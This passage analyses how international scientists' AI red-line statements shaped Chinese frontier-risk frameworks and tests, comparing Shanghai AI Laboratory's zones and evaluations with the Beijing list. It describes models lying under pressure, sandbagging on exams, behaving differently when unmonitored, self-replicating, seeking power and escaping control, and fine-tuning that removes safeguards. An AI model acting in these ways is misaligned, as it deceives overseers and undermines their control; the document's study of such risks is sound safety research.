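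Whether or not Zhou drew the lines himself, other speakers were raising the same ideas that week. Andrew Yao, a convener of the dialogues, took part in a panel at the same opening session and named threats to human survival as one of three kinds of AI risk. At the forum on 5 July, where Zhou gave the closing remarks, Bengio called for risk thresholds and early-warning mechanisms, according to Concordia AI. Zhang Ya-Qin, another convener, wanted "clear red lines for AI development and use". Zeng Yi explained why safety red lines matter. Yang Yaodong of Peking University was most worried about systems that copy and improve themselves, and Dawn Song of Berkeley about agents that start to seek power. All five of these forum speakers had signed the Beijing statement four months earlier.

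Zhou could also have influenced the Venice statement. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), a feature from the state news agency's Belt and Road service, reports that he spoke at the Venice dialogue and gave a "special report" on his laboratory's safety work, so he could have suggested ideas to the people drafting the statement. If he did, his own vocabulary does not appear in the text, which mentions neither a balance between safety and capability nor a ladder. An early-warning threshold could be a yellow line under another name, but the signatories credited the idea to company policies.

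The Xinhua writer also gives a different account of who learned from whom. In the December paper, written in English for other researchers, the laboratory credits the red lines to an international meeting. Eight months later, the Xinhua writer describes Venice as a place where China presented its "solutions" to the world, and mentions neither the red lines nor the consensus statement. Both accounts can be true, since Zhou may have taught and learned at the same meeting, but they show how much the credit depends on the audience. A search for the dialogues' influence only in China's official media would have missed the laboratory's citation.

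### Concordia AI in Seoul

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, made an earlier Chinese reference to the Beijing lines in May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting. Speaking to ministers at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting on AI safety, he asked governments to agree on international red lines, which he defined as risks that "may be intolerable to the international community". Concordia AI published a lightly edited transcript of the speech.

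He said the lines could draw on several existing efforts. He took large-scale disinformation, cybersecurity and biosecurity from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had signed at the previous summit, in Britain. He cited deception and autonomous replication as examples from the "consensus on five red lines" of the recent dialogue in Beijing. He also asked for the section on misuse of science in the summit's expert report to cover chemistry as well as biology.

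This is useful because Tse linked each risk to a source. He cited an intergovernmental declaration for cyberattacks and biological weapons, although the Beijing statement covers both, and cited Beijing only for deception and replication. All of these risks reappeared in some form in Framework 1.0 a year later. If its drafters still thought as Tse did in Seoul, the dialogues contributed mainly to the part about models that act against their makers, and the misuse categories would have been included anyway.

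Red lines were the first of Tse's three "pillars". The second was continuous testing for "early warning indicators" through an international network that could detect when a model anywhere in the world was approaching a red line. The third was a set of response protocols, such as further safety research and human oversight "until proven safe", that would start when a model crossed certain risk thresholds. Tse proposed most of the Venice scheme four months before the Venice dialogue, and before Zhou's speech in July.

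In Seoul, Tse said "early warning indicators", whereas the Venice signatories wrote "early-warning thresholds". Concordia AI used Tse's phrase for the yellow lines when it described Framework 1.0 in 2025. This is weak evidence, since anyone might have thought of the phrase, but it suggests that the framework's warning stage came from Concordia AI's own earlier work and that the Venice statement was a parallel text rather than a source.

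Concordia AI also links Zhou's law to the framework. Its recap calls Framework 1.0, which the laboratory released under the name SafeWork-F1, one of several "concrete follow-ups to operationalize this idea". Together with the Seoul remarks and the December paper, this shows that both of the framework's partners had publicly cited the Beijing lines before they released it, Concordia AI fourteen months earlier and Shanghai AI Laboratory seven. A reference to the dialogues in the framework itself would add little to this evidence.

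### Who signed and who wrote

Chinese organisations other than Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have also had people at the dialogues. The table lists nine Chinese signatories, each with a related text or talk by the signatory or their organisation. The signatures come from the lists that IDAIS publishes for its first four meetings.

| Person | Organisation | Statement signed | Related text or talk | Which came first |
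|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang Chao | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice, September 2024 | AI-45° Law paper, December 2024 | Signature |
| Lu Chaochao | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice, September 2024; Shanghai, July 2025 | AI-45° Law paper, December 2024 | Venice signature |
| Brian Tse | Concordia AI | Shanghai, July 2025 | Seoul remarks, May 2024; Concordia AI co-wrote Framework 1.0, July 2025 | Seoul remarks |
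| Wei Kai | CAICT | Shanghai, July 2025 | Talk on CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark, July 2024 | Talk |
| Hu Naying | CAICT | Shanghai, July 2025 | AI safety commitments of CAICT and AIIA, December 2024 | Commitments |
| Zhang Peng | Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) | Beijing, March 2024 | Company's signature on the Seoul safety commitments, May 2024 | Signature on the statement |
| Tang Jie | Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) | Venice, September 2024 | Company's signature on the Seoul safety commitments, May 2024 | Company's commitments |
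| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Ditchley Park, October 2023; Beijing, March 2024; Venice, September 2024 | Talk on red lines, July 2024 | First two signatures |
| Pan Xudong | Fudan University | Shanghai, July 2025 | Paper on models that copy themselves, December 2024 | Paper |

In five of the nine rows, the Chinese text or talk came before the person signed a statement (last column). These cases cannot show that signing led the person to write about red lines, although the person may have read an earlier statement without signing it.

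The links also differ a lot in strength. Yang and Lu wrote the paper listed in their rows of the table. For Hu, Zhang and Tang, the table shows only that they held senior positions in an organisation that made a promise, which somebody else may have drafted. Hu chairs a group on AI security governance in AIIA, the industry alliance behind the commitments, and Wei chairs its general working group. Both would have been well placed to bring ideas from the dialogues into the alliance's work, but only after July 2025. Nobody from CAICT appears on any of the lists before then, so the first version of the commitments cannot have been influenced by a CAICT signatory.

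Wei was already talking about limits at the forum in July 2024, a year before he signed. According to Concordia AI, he stressed the role of CAICT's benchmark in assessing "red lines or bottom lines" in the development and use of AI. "Bottom line" (底线) is a common term in Chinese official language for a minimum standard that must be met. If Wei used the two terms as rough equivalents, his red lines may have had more to do with Chinese regulation than with the list the scientists had signed in Beijing. CAICT's benchmark also focused on social ethics, which the Beijing red lines leave out.

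Zhang, of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement in March 2024. Two months later, his company was among the sixteen that joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, promising governments that they would set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish a safety framework. Signing the Beijing statement may have made Zhang more willing to join, but the Seoul commitments are an obvious explanation, independent of the dialogues, for thresholds in any later Zhipu document.

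Zeng is the best example of a signatory who took the idea of red lines and changed it. He signed the first three statements, and has since used red lines as the starting point of an argument for the symbiosis of people and machines. His slides on this argument link to a work on "rethinking the redlines" at his own research centre. They discuss at length AI that can evolve by itself and might learn to exploit human limitations to reach its goals. This is recognisably the subject of the Beijing red line on self-improvement, but the Beijing statement does not include symbiosis as a remedy. Zeng could equally have influenced the statement, because he was present when the scientists agreed on the list.

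Thirteen of the 24 people who signed the International Dialogues on AI Safety statement in Beijing came from China, including the head of research at ByteDance and the leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

### Briefings for officials and executives

Ideas from the dialogues could also spread without signatories writing anything. After three of the first four meetings, the scientists presented their conclusions to people in power, twice to Chinese officials and company heads.

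The organisers' release on the Beijing briefing, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, names one of the executives, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, but none of the officials. The talks centred on the need for international cooperation, a goal the Chinese government already supported, so the officials may have been enthusiastic about cooperation rather than any particular red line.

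IDAIS's account of the Venice briefing mentions a group of policymakers and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, who also signed the statement. The scientists gave them the statement and discussed how other countries could help carry it out. The account mentions no Chinese officials, so if a Chinese document resembles the Venice statement, the resemblance is more likely to come from someone who read or signed the statement than from this briefing.

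The third briefing, in Shanghai in July 2025, was again for senior Chinese officials and executives of Chinese technology companies. The scientists presented their statement on deception and argued for a coordinated global response. The briefing came too late to affect Framework 1.0 but before the September 2025 version of TC260's governance framework.

Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, had further meetings around the World AI Conference that month. Concordia AI reports that he, Yao and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, who talked about "coordinating development with safety". Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and told the ministry that AI must stay under human control. It is unclear from the official summaries whether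 anyone discussed a specific danger such as self-copying or deception.

These meetings provide little evidence about the statements' effect, because almost everything known about the meetings comes from the organisers, who wanted them to succeed, and from official summaries with little detail.

At a safety session at the 2025 conference, Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission praised the AI-45° Law as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. The laboratory had developed that part of the December paper itself. The paper's red lines, which the laboratory had borrowed from IDAIS, do not appear in Concordia AI's account of his speech. Officials have reason to prefer a principle with a Chinese author, and a planning agency can also accept the law's balance between safety and development more easily than a list of prohibitions.

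### What shared people cannot show

Much of the overlap between signatories and framework authors would exist even if the dialogues had changed nobody's mind. The organisers of a meeting on extreme AI risks invite people who already worry about those risks and who would have written risk frameworks anyway, since that is their job.

Pan's paper on models that copy themselves came out seven months before he signed the Shanghai statement, and it was the kind of work that would make an organiser want to invite him. Tse had been asking ministers for red lines for over a year before he signed. Concordia AI was already campaigning for red lines by then, though the signatures and the July 2025 framework alone could easily give the impression that it took up the cause through the dialogues.

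Signing a statement does not prove that the signatory holds every view in it. Zhang Ya-Qin helped to convene the Beijing meeting that called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. Four months later, at the forum in Shanghai, he suggested 10 per cent. At the same forum, Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who had signed none of the statements, supported one third.

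Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, signed none of the statements but has raised a similar concern. He briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July, according to Concordia AI, he warned the World AI Conference that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". This is very close to the Beijing statement's red line on self-improvement, and Zheng has more direct access to the Chinese leadership than most of the signatories. He may have heard the argument from colleagues who signed, but he may also have worked it out from the technology, as many people had before 2024.

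Selection can explain why a person at the dialogues cared about self-copying or deception. It explains less well why four researchers who already had their own law and ladder would name exactly the five Beijing lines and credit them to IDAIS. If they had only shared the concern, they could have written their own list, as Zeng and others have done.

A better test would compare what the same people wrote before and after they took part in a dialogue. Zhou and his colleagues are the closest case. According to the newspaper's account of his July 2024 speech, Zhou already had the complete law and ladder, described the loss of human control as a film plot, and cited the 2023 open letter as the authority for taking extreme risks seriously. He then spoke in Venice, and two of his researchers signed the statement. The December paper kept the law and the ladder and added the five red lines from Beijing.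 Some of the difference may come from the reporting, since a newspaper summary is a poor record of a speech. The laboratory itself attributed the addition of the red lines to the dialogues.

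## How far the Shanghai framework's red and yellow lines match the statements

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI had both publicly cited the Beijing red lines by the time they released Framework 1.0. Their framework includes some of the Beijing dangers almost unchanged, keeps familiar names for others but changes what they cover, and has no separate heading for power seeking.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab's technical report applying the scheme to 18 models, is the best guide to how it works in practice. The researchers stopped testing on 10 July 2025, twelve days before the Shanghai dialogue opened, so the dialogue's statement came too late to shape the tests.

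### Working backwards from a bad outcome

Framework 1.0 has six stages for developers, which the project's *Publications* page lists as identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. In the first stage, the developer identifies risks, which the project's main page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts into four domains by where the danger starts. Misuse starts with a malicious outsider, and loss of control starts with a model's own tendency to undermine human control. Accidents start with an operator's mistake or a model's misjudgement, for example in a power station. Systemic risks come from a poor fit between the technology and the institutions around it.

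The lines belong to the second stage, and the laboratory defines them in two ways. The technical report's abstract defines red lines as "intolerable thresholds" and yellow lines as "early warning indicators". Its introduction defines red lines as "unacceptable outcomes" and yellow lines as "concrete threat scenarios" that could contribute to those outcomes. A tester can measure whether a model has passed a threshold, but an outcome happens in the world, perhaps months after release.

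The two definitions fit together if the developer works backwards from an outcome it refuses to accept. It lists the ways a model could help bring that outcome about, then looks for test results that would show one of those ways has become realistic. The tester sees only the test results, and whether they are evidence about the outcome depends on the reasoning that connects the two.

That reasoning is the E-T-C analysis, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides into three parts. The deployment environment is the setting in which the model runs, including its users, the local rules and any oversight. The threat source is the person, fault or tendency that could set off the harm. The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to occur. Developers should look hardest for "bottleneck capabilities", whose presence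 or absence determines whether the harm can occur.

A bank could use a closed network to run a model that writes very convincing fraudulent emails for staff training. The capability would be present, but no criminal would have access to it. If the same model were on a public website that didn't ask for a name, the capability, the criminal and an environment that gives the criminal access would all be present. Tse and colleagues make the general point that a new environment can greatly change a model's risk even if its abilities stay the same.

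This differs from the Beijing statement, whose lines on replication and cyberattacks depend on what a system is "able" to do. The Beijing statement doesn't specify whether testers should measure a model alone or together with its safeguards. E-T-C analysis counts safeguards as part of the environment. This makes the line easier to apply, but it also lets a developer get back under the line by changing the environment without changing the model's abilities.

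The third stage, analysis, continues for as long as the model is in use. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the drafters recommend that developers estimate a model's abilities before building it, using scaling laws (patterns that link a model's performance to the size of its training). They also recommend testing the model before release and monitoring it afterwards.

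### What the zones require

The two lines divide models into three zones. A model in the green zone poses manageable risks, and its developer may release it normally as long as monitoring continues. In the yellow zone, the developer must strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model and how. In the red zone, it must suspend "development and/or deployment" until it has adequately reduced the risk.

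Because of the words "and/or", a company that cancels a release but keeps training the same model internally would seem to comply. Zhang and colleagues describe the consequence even more mildly, writing that crossing a red line "can trigger" restrictions on further development or release.

The yellow line resembles the early-warning threshold of the Venice statement, but a Venice threshold is a level of capability, while a yellow line in Framework 1.0 marks a scenario that also depends on the setting and the likely culprit. The obligations differ even more. A developer above the Venice threshold must give its government a safety case, whereas one in the yellow zone has to add safeguards, but the laboratory's description of the zone doesn't require it to convince anybody outside the company. The governance stage seems to have the same inward focus. Tse and colleagues write that in Framework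 2.0 it concentrates on the developer's own risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability.

A drafter working closely from the Venice text would probably have kept the safety case, which is its most distinctive demand.

### The Beijing list beside the seven areas

The laboratory tested its 18 models in seven areas from three of the framework's four domains, leaving out accidents. The table splits the first Beijing line into replication and self-improvement because they correspond to different areas.

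| Beijing line | Nearest area in the laboratory's report | What the laboratory means by it | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Self-replication | An agent sets up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision | Close |
| Self-improvement | Uncontrolled AI research and development | A model appears to share its developers' goal but secretly pursues another | Mostly in name |
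| Power seeking | None | | Missing |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Biological and chemical risks | Dangerous knowledge, and skill at finding faults in laboratory protocols | Partial, as nuclear weapons are absent |
| Cyberattacks | Cyber offence | Breaking into test servers, and turning a weakness into a working attack | Close |
| Deception | Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, and hiding ability during tests | Partial |
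| None | Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting people's or models' opinions by unfair or hidden means | Addition |
| None | Collusion | Several agents cooperating to defraud people | Addition |

Replication is the closest match. Both texts concern a system that copies itself without human control, but the Beijing signatories required "explicit human approval and assistance", whereas the laboratory looks for copying without human supervision. If an employee secretly helped a model copy itself onto a rented server, the copying would break the Beijing rule because it lacked approval, but it might not count as self-replication for the laboratory, since a person was involved throughout. The laboratory also defines a copy as the weights, the application code and the software environment. The Beijing wording is broader in one way, because it also covers a model that builds a different system as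 capable as itself.

Both texts use some form of the word "autonomous" for cyberattacks. The laboratory's harder test requires a model to analyse a vulnerability and write a working exploit for it (a program that takes advantage of the weakness) on its own. Its other test is a "capture the flag" exercise, a standard type of hacking contest, in which the model has to break into a server and find hidden text. Neither test involves "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", the condition in the Beijing line.

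The framework's "uncontrolled AI R&D" area is an odd match for Beijing's line on self-improvement. The laboratory describes a model that "strategically" appears to go along with its developers while it pursues an "inner mesa-objective", a goal that emerged during training and differs from the one the developers intended. This is closer to Beijing's line on deception, although the area's name suggests tests of whether a model can make a better model without permission. An honest model that rewrote its own training code without permission would break Beijing's self-improvement rule but could still be acceptable under the laboratory's description. The project's main page now defines the area as AI research and development "outside intended control", which is much closer to Beijing's rule.

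Comparing only the headings would hide this mismatch and make self-improvement look like one of the closest matches between the two lists.

The deception line offers the best chance of finding a direct borrowing, because the Beijing version is unusual in depending on the other four lines. The laboratory tests for dishonesty under pressure, when a model makes a statement that contradicts what it believes so that a person will accept it as true. The statement can be on any subject and made to anyone. The laboratory also tests for sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms in an evaluation so that people underestimate what it can do.

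Sandbagging is fairly close to the Beijing idea, as both concern a model that hides its abilities from the people checking it. But the laboratory's version covers only a model that does this "intentionally", whereas the Beijing wording covers a misunderstanding whatever its cause. The term was also common among AI safety researchers well outside the dialogues. The laboratory does not tie sandbagging to the other areas on its list, so its version lacks the feature of the Beijing list that would be hardest to explain by coincidence.

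The weapons match is partial because none of the seven areas covers nuclear weapons. Chinese authors had no general reason to avoid the subject. TC260's governance framework mentions nuclear weapons along with biological and chemical ones, as Zhang and colleagues note. The reasons for the omission may be practical. Building a nuclear bomb requires materials that very few people can obtain, so a lack of chatbot advice is less likely to be what stops someone, and a civilian laboratory is poorly placed to write test questions on bomb design.

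Of the two additions, persuasion has some connection to the missing line. The Beijing signatories did not want systems to unduly increase their "power and influence", which a model could do by changing people's minds through hidden means. But the laboratory is concerned with the shift of opinion itself. A model can talk a stranger out of a vaccination without gaining power over anyone, and it can gain power without persuasion, for example by secretly collecting passwords.

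Collusion doesn't fit the scheme very well. The laboratory's example is several agents working together on a fraud, for instance by impersonating people to get money or sensitive information. The laboratory classes this as a systemic risk and gives it no zone, because how one model's capability relates to the risk is not enough to assess it. The Beijing lines have the same limit, because they all begin with "No AI system" and don't mention groups of systems.

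The wording closest to the dialogues' is outside the list, in the introduction to the technical report, where the laboratory writes that "AI safety is a global public good". This is nearly the title of the Venice statement, which two of the laboratory's researchers had signed ten months earlier. They may well have remembered it, but "global public good" is a common phrase in writing about international cooperation, and its use here is no evidence of where the categories came from.

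### One line worked through: biological weapons

The biological red line shows how a Beijing prohibition changed once someone had to test for it. The Beijing version forbids systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction. Zhang and colleagues quote a biological red line from Framework 1.0 about "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents".

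Both lines measure a model by its effect on people, since lowering a barrier to doing something makes people more able to do it. The framework's version is broader in some respects. It covers dangerous agents as well as finished weapons, so it would include someone who obtained and passed on a lethal bacterium with a model's help, without designing anything. The quoted phrase also lacks the word "substantially", so taken literally it would cover any improvement, including the kind a good textbook provides. The laboratory does use a similar qualifier when it describes its tests, which concern abilities that could "significantly lower technical barriers".

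The next step is to describe how this could happen. The threat source might be a small group with some laboratory training and bad intentions, and the environment might be a public chatbot with weak filters. The enabling capability the laboratory considers is troubleshooting experiments. Written instructions for many procedures are easy to find, but biological experiments often fail for reasons the instructions don't mention. Seeing what went wrong takes an experienced person, so a model that can do it removes a real obstacle.

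The scenario leads to measurable indicators. The laboratory tested whether models could identify errors in lab protocols and suggest corrections. A second biology test measured models' dangerous knowledge and reasoning, and how often they refused inappropriate requests for such information. Chemistry had a similar knowledge test. Zhang and colleagues also name two published benchmarks that the drafters recommend for biology. WMDP-Bio is a set of questions that stands in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons, and LAB-Bench tests practical research skills.

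These scores put a model in a zone, and the zone determines what the developer should do. The weak step is inferring from a score whether a model has crossed the red line, which concerns what people can do with the model's help. The tests involve no people, and a model could answer every question correctly and still teach a novice poorly. An uplift study with volunteers would measure this more directly, though it would cost more and raise its own safety problems.

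The laboratory acknowledged that it could not rule out the yellow zone for most models in biology and chemistry, and wrote that only "detailed threat modeling and in-depth assessment" would justify stronger claims. The framework treats this result as a provisional label. The Beijing statement is stricter because it requires developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross a line, and failing to rule out a risk does not meet that requirement.

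### From a ban to a decision rule

The two documents use "red line" differently. In Beijing, the scientists wrote a prohibition that applies to every AI system, with no exceptions or expiry date. It doesn't cover what a company should do after a bad test result. In Framework 1.0, a red line is a point in a procedure. If a model reaches it, the developer has to stop some activity, reduce the risk and assess the model again.

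A company might find that its new model falls in the red zone for biology. It then adds filters that block questions about dangerous agents, limits access to customers whose identity it has checked, and runs the tests again. If the model now falls in the yellow zone, the company can release it to those customers and still follow the framework. Whether the release also respects the Beijing line depends on whether "AI system" means the model or the whole product with its filters, since the added safeguards leave the model's knowledge of biology unchanged.

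There is a good case for the change, because a prohibition that nobody can test for does not restrain anyone. Zhang and colleagues describe such policies as advance commitments, in which a developer decides on safety measures before it knows whether a model will need them. They compare this approach to fire-resistant building codes, which stop fires from starting, rather than to fire escapes. Deciding early matters because a company with a finished product and a launch date will find it hard to think calmly about stopping.

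The framework drops the word "never". "Until adequately mitigated" is a much weaker promise, particularly when the company that wants to sell the model also judges whether the mitigation is adequate. As a partial remedy, Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators make catastrophic-risk evaluations compulsory and require leading developers to maintain such policies. That would bring the framework closer to what the Beijing signatories had in mind, but the state would have to do it. In July 2025 the framework was only a voluntary model for other developers.

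### What Framework 2.0 kept

In February 2026, the laboratory published version 1.5 of its risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Zhou Bowen and Lu Chaochao. It covers five areas instead of seven. The version number refers to the tests, and the framework document went straight from 1.0 to 2.0 in July 2026.

Framework 2.0 has the same six stages, and its definitions of the lines are now consistent. Tse and colleagues, who build on it, define red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early-warning indicators for escalating safety measures. They list its red lines under five subjects: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical safety, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The details are in four tables, so biology and chemistry most likely share one.

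Of the seven areas of 2025, the misuse headings and persuasion remain. Self-replication, deception and uncontrolled research no longer have their own headings and would most naturally fall under loss of control. Collusion has no red line, and nuclear weapons are still absent.

This merger is probably a smaller change than it looks. The seven areas were things to test, whereas the 2026 headings are red lines, and Zhang and colleagues report that Framework 1.0 already had thresholds for "loss of control scenarios". The laboratory seems to have split that category up for its experiments, which the framework's drafters did not need to do. The treatment of chemistry did improve, because it now has a red line that Tse and colleagues name separately from biology.

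The merged heading matters for power seeking, which had no test of its own in 2025. Zhang and colleagues describe loss of control as an AI that evades its creators and "acquires resources autonomously to replicate itself and amass power". By that definition, loss of control included power seeking from the start. The project's main page defines loss of control as systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". It distinguishes an active form, in which AI systems undermine human control, from a passive form, in which human oversight gradually shrinks.

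The framework's passive wording covers a case that the Beijing wording handles badly, in which an office hands a helpful agent more and more decisions until nobody there could do the work without it. The framework's definition applies once people can no longer take the decisions back, even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

The framework misses other cases. An agent that gives itself administrator rights probably breaches the Beijing line, but the company's engineers can remove those rights the same afternoon, so nobody has lost control. The Beijing signatories wanted to forbid the first steps, which might end in loss of control as the project defines it. A yellow line could cover those steps, for instance by counting how often an agent takes permissions it doesn't need. Without such an indicator, Framework 2.0 covers power seeking only after it has succeeded.

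One phrase on the project's main page suggests a more direct link to the dialogues. The page gives the threat source for loss of control as "model control-undermining propensity", and the scientists in Shanghai warned in July 2025 of systems with the "capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' control. The phrase is hard to date because the page has had at least one update since, for version 1.5. The influence could equally have run from the framework to the statement, as Tse and Lu both signed the statement in Shanghai a few days before their organisations presented Framework 1.0.

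### The open-weight framework

Later in 2026, Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI adapted the scheme for models whose weights anyone can download. Tse is listed first among the contributors. The three contributors from Z.AI do not include its founder or its chief scientist, who had signed IDAIS statements. Concordia AI and FAR.AI, the non-profit that used to house the dialogues, co-hosted a workshop during the 2026 World AI Conference, where Concordia AI discussed the subject.

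Tse and colleagues adopt the red and yellow lines of Framework 2.0, but they argue that its safeguards assume the developer still controls access to the model. In the yellow zone, a company using Framework 2.0 can check users' identities, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and supervise where it runs. Once it has published the weights, it can't do any of these or take the model back.

Tse and colleagues respond with a wider safety margin. They repeat the E-T-C analysis and find that publishing a model makes each part worse. The environment could be anything from a hospital to a bedroom. There are also more threat sources, and they sort the people who might misuse a model into four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tricks to well-resourced actors with as much computing power as a developer. One tier can also help another, since a professional team can strip out a model's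 safeguards once and put the result online for amateurs to download.

Enabling capability depends on what the most skilled opponent could get out of the model. Developers should therefore attack their own model before release, including by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of examples) for harmful purposes, and judge it by the worst result. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a few steps of such training removed a model's safeguards. In another case, ten unrelated examples restored knowledge that developers had tried to erase.

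An open-weight model therefore reaches a line sooner. To illustrate with invented numbers, a hosted model might enter the yellow zone when it solves 60 per cent of a set of protocol problems. A model whose weights are due to be published might enter it at 45 per cent as released, because hostile training could raise the score and many more people could use the model. Tse and colleagues publish no figures of this kind. They recommend an overall judgement and explicitly reject a separate test for each dimension, so two careful developers could end up with different margins.

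They also add a fourth dimension, societal resilience, which means a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. Good computer security, public education about disinformation and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders all contribute to it. A model crosses a threshold when environment, threat source and capability together exceed what the society can absorb. The same model may therefore be acceptable in one year and unacceptable in another.

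This differs greatly from the Beijing statement, whose red lines applied everywhere. It makes some sense, because advice about making a pathogen is less dangerous if no supplier will sell the DNA. But Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", and people can download published weights in countries with no DNA screening as easily as in countries with strict controls. A cautious developer would have to set its threshold by the least protected place, but the framework doesn't include that instruction.

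The zones have different rules for open-weight models. In the green zone, a developer may publish the weights in full if the risk would stay acceptable even for versions that somebody has deliberately corrupted. In the yellow zone, it should release the model more slowly or narrowly, such as by giving access to selected researchers or offering the model through its own servers while it decides about the weights. In the red zone, it suspends the release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after publication, the developer can no longer suspend the release, and only the wider community of hosting sites and users can respond.

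Z.AI had already tried the yellow-zone route. Citing dual-use risks, it first let selected security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in a controlled setting, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of the practice they recommend. The release at least shows that a Chinese company was willing to delay publishing its weights for safety reasons, though Z.AI is a co-author of their document.

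Among the remedies, Tse and colleagues particularly favor filtering dangerous material out of the training data, because a user can't reactivate an ability that the model never learned. The London signatories had made the same suggestion for biology in April 2026. Tse moves in the same circles as the signatories, but the framework bases the recommendation on experimental papers, at least two of them from 2025, so the drafters didn't need the London statement to arrive at it.

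### Why loss of control drops out

The open-weight framework covers misuse and accidents. Tse and colleagues write that they leave out loss-of-control and systemic risks because there is "no substantial evidence" that publishing a model's weights makes these risks worse than keeping the weights private. They promise to add them if such evidence appears. As a result, the discussion of risks largely omits deception and autonomous replication, the dangers that Tse had credited to the Beijing meeting two years earlier. It still covers those he had credited to the Bletchley Declaration.

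The omission is only partial. For thresholds, the authors adopt the red lines of Framework 2.0, including the one for loss of control, and say that a developer should suspend a release if its model crosses any of them. Strictly, then, a developer has to monitor a red line that the chapter on identifying risks does not help it look for. The authors also return to deception in the part on transparency, where they warn that models which reason at length before answering have more room to form a harmful intention while their visible answers stay harmless. They want developers to disclose whether anyone monitors that hidden reasoning.

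The reason Tse and colleagues give is that publishing a model's weights has not been shown to add to the danger of it escaping control. They do not claim that open-weight models can't escape control. Their position is defensible, because a model's tendency to resist its developers comes from its training and doesn't change when somebody uploads the file. Publication may even help, since outside researchers can look inside the model for signs of deception, which they can't do through a company's website.

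Still, some of the authors' own points weaken their case. They report that ordinary fine-tuning with harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, so published models will have modified versions whose behaviour the original developer has never tested. They also stress that nobody can recall a model after release, and the ability to recall or shut down a system is a large part of controlling it. Open release affects self-copying most directly, because a model can download its own weights from a public website.

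"No substantial evidence" is also a weak reason to leave out a danger when few people have looked for that evidence. The framework calls for lower thresholds for open models because estimates of their remaining risk are more uncertain than those for closed models. The same caution would have kept loss of control on the list.

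## How Chinese groups have tested models against the lines

The Beijing signatories wrote in March 2024 that researchers still had to develop methods for applying the red lines. By February 2026, three Chinese groups had published tests covering most of the dangers on the Beijing list. Two of the groups tested some of the same models for self-copying and reached opposite conclusions about whether AI had crossed that red line.

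### The Shanghai tests

In July 2025, Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory reported on 18 models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Thirteen had downloadable weights. The researchers measured each model's general ability on 12 benchmarks in subjects such as coding and mathematics, then tested for risks in seven areas. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues published an update with newer models and harder scenarios.

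| Area | Test in 2025 | Verdict in 2025 | New in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking contests; writing a working attack without help | No model past the yellow line | 32 test environments; best score 0.335 out of 1 |
| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; questions on dangerous knowledge | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models | No new tests |
| Persuasion | Conversations meant to change the opinions of people and of other models | Most models yellow | Ten newer models |
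| Deception | Lying under pressure; hiding ability in an exam | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Effects of small amounts of bad training data |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Comparing a model's answers when it is and isn't monitored | No model past the yellow line | Agents that change their own memory, tools and settings |
| Self-replication | Keeping an online service running as demand grows | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Keeping a service running while something shuts it down |
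| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No verdict | No new tests |

The laboratory's main finding in 2025 was that no model had crossed a red line. The evidence for this is much stronger in cyber offence, where the researchers were confident that every model was below even the yellow line, than in biology and chemistry, where most models may already have crossed that line. The researchers also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually getting worse in newer models.

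A model can receive a green verdict even if it behaved badly. The laboratory tested for deception with the MASK benchmark, which first finds out what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Liu and colleagues report substantial dishonesty in their 2026 summary of this experiment, with "approximately 83% yielding to external pressure". Most models were still in the green zone for deception, so the yellow line must be some way above the point at which a model starts lying.

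To test whether models can hide their abilities, the laboratory gave each one a general-knowledge exam called MMLU, then asked it to aim for a particular accuracy and compared the two results. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also better at underperforming on request. This is awkward for regulators because developers train assistants to follow instructions.

The exam shows that a model can hide its ability when told to, but not that it would choose to, so it doesn't fully match the laboratory's own definition of sandbagging, which requires intent. It fits the Beijing deception line better in one respect, because that line is about what a system is "able" to do. But the Beijing signatories were worried about a model that hides its ability to copy itself or help build weapons, and a general knowledge exam doesn't test for that.

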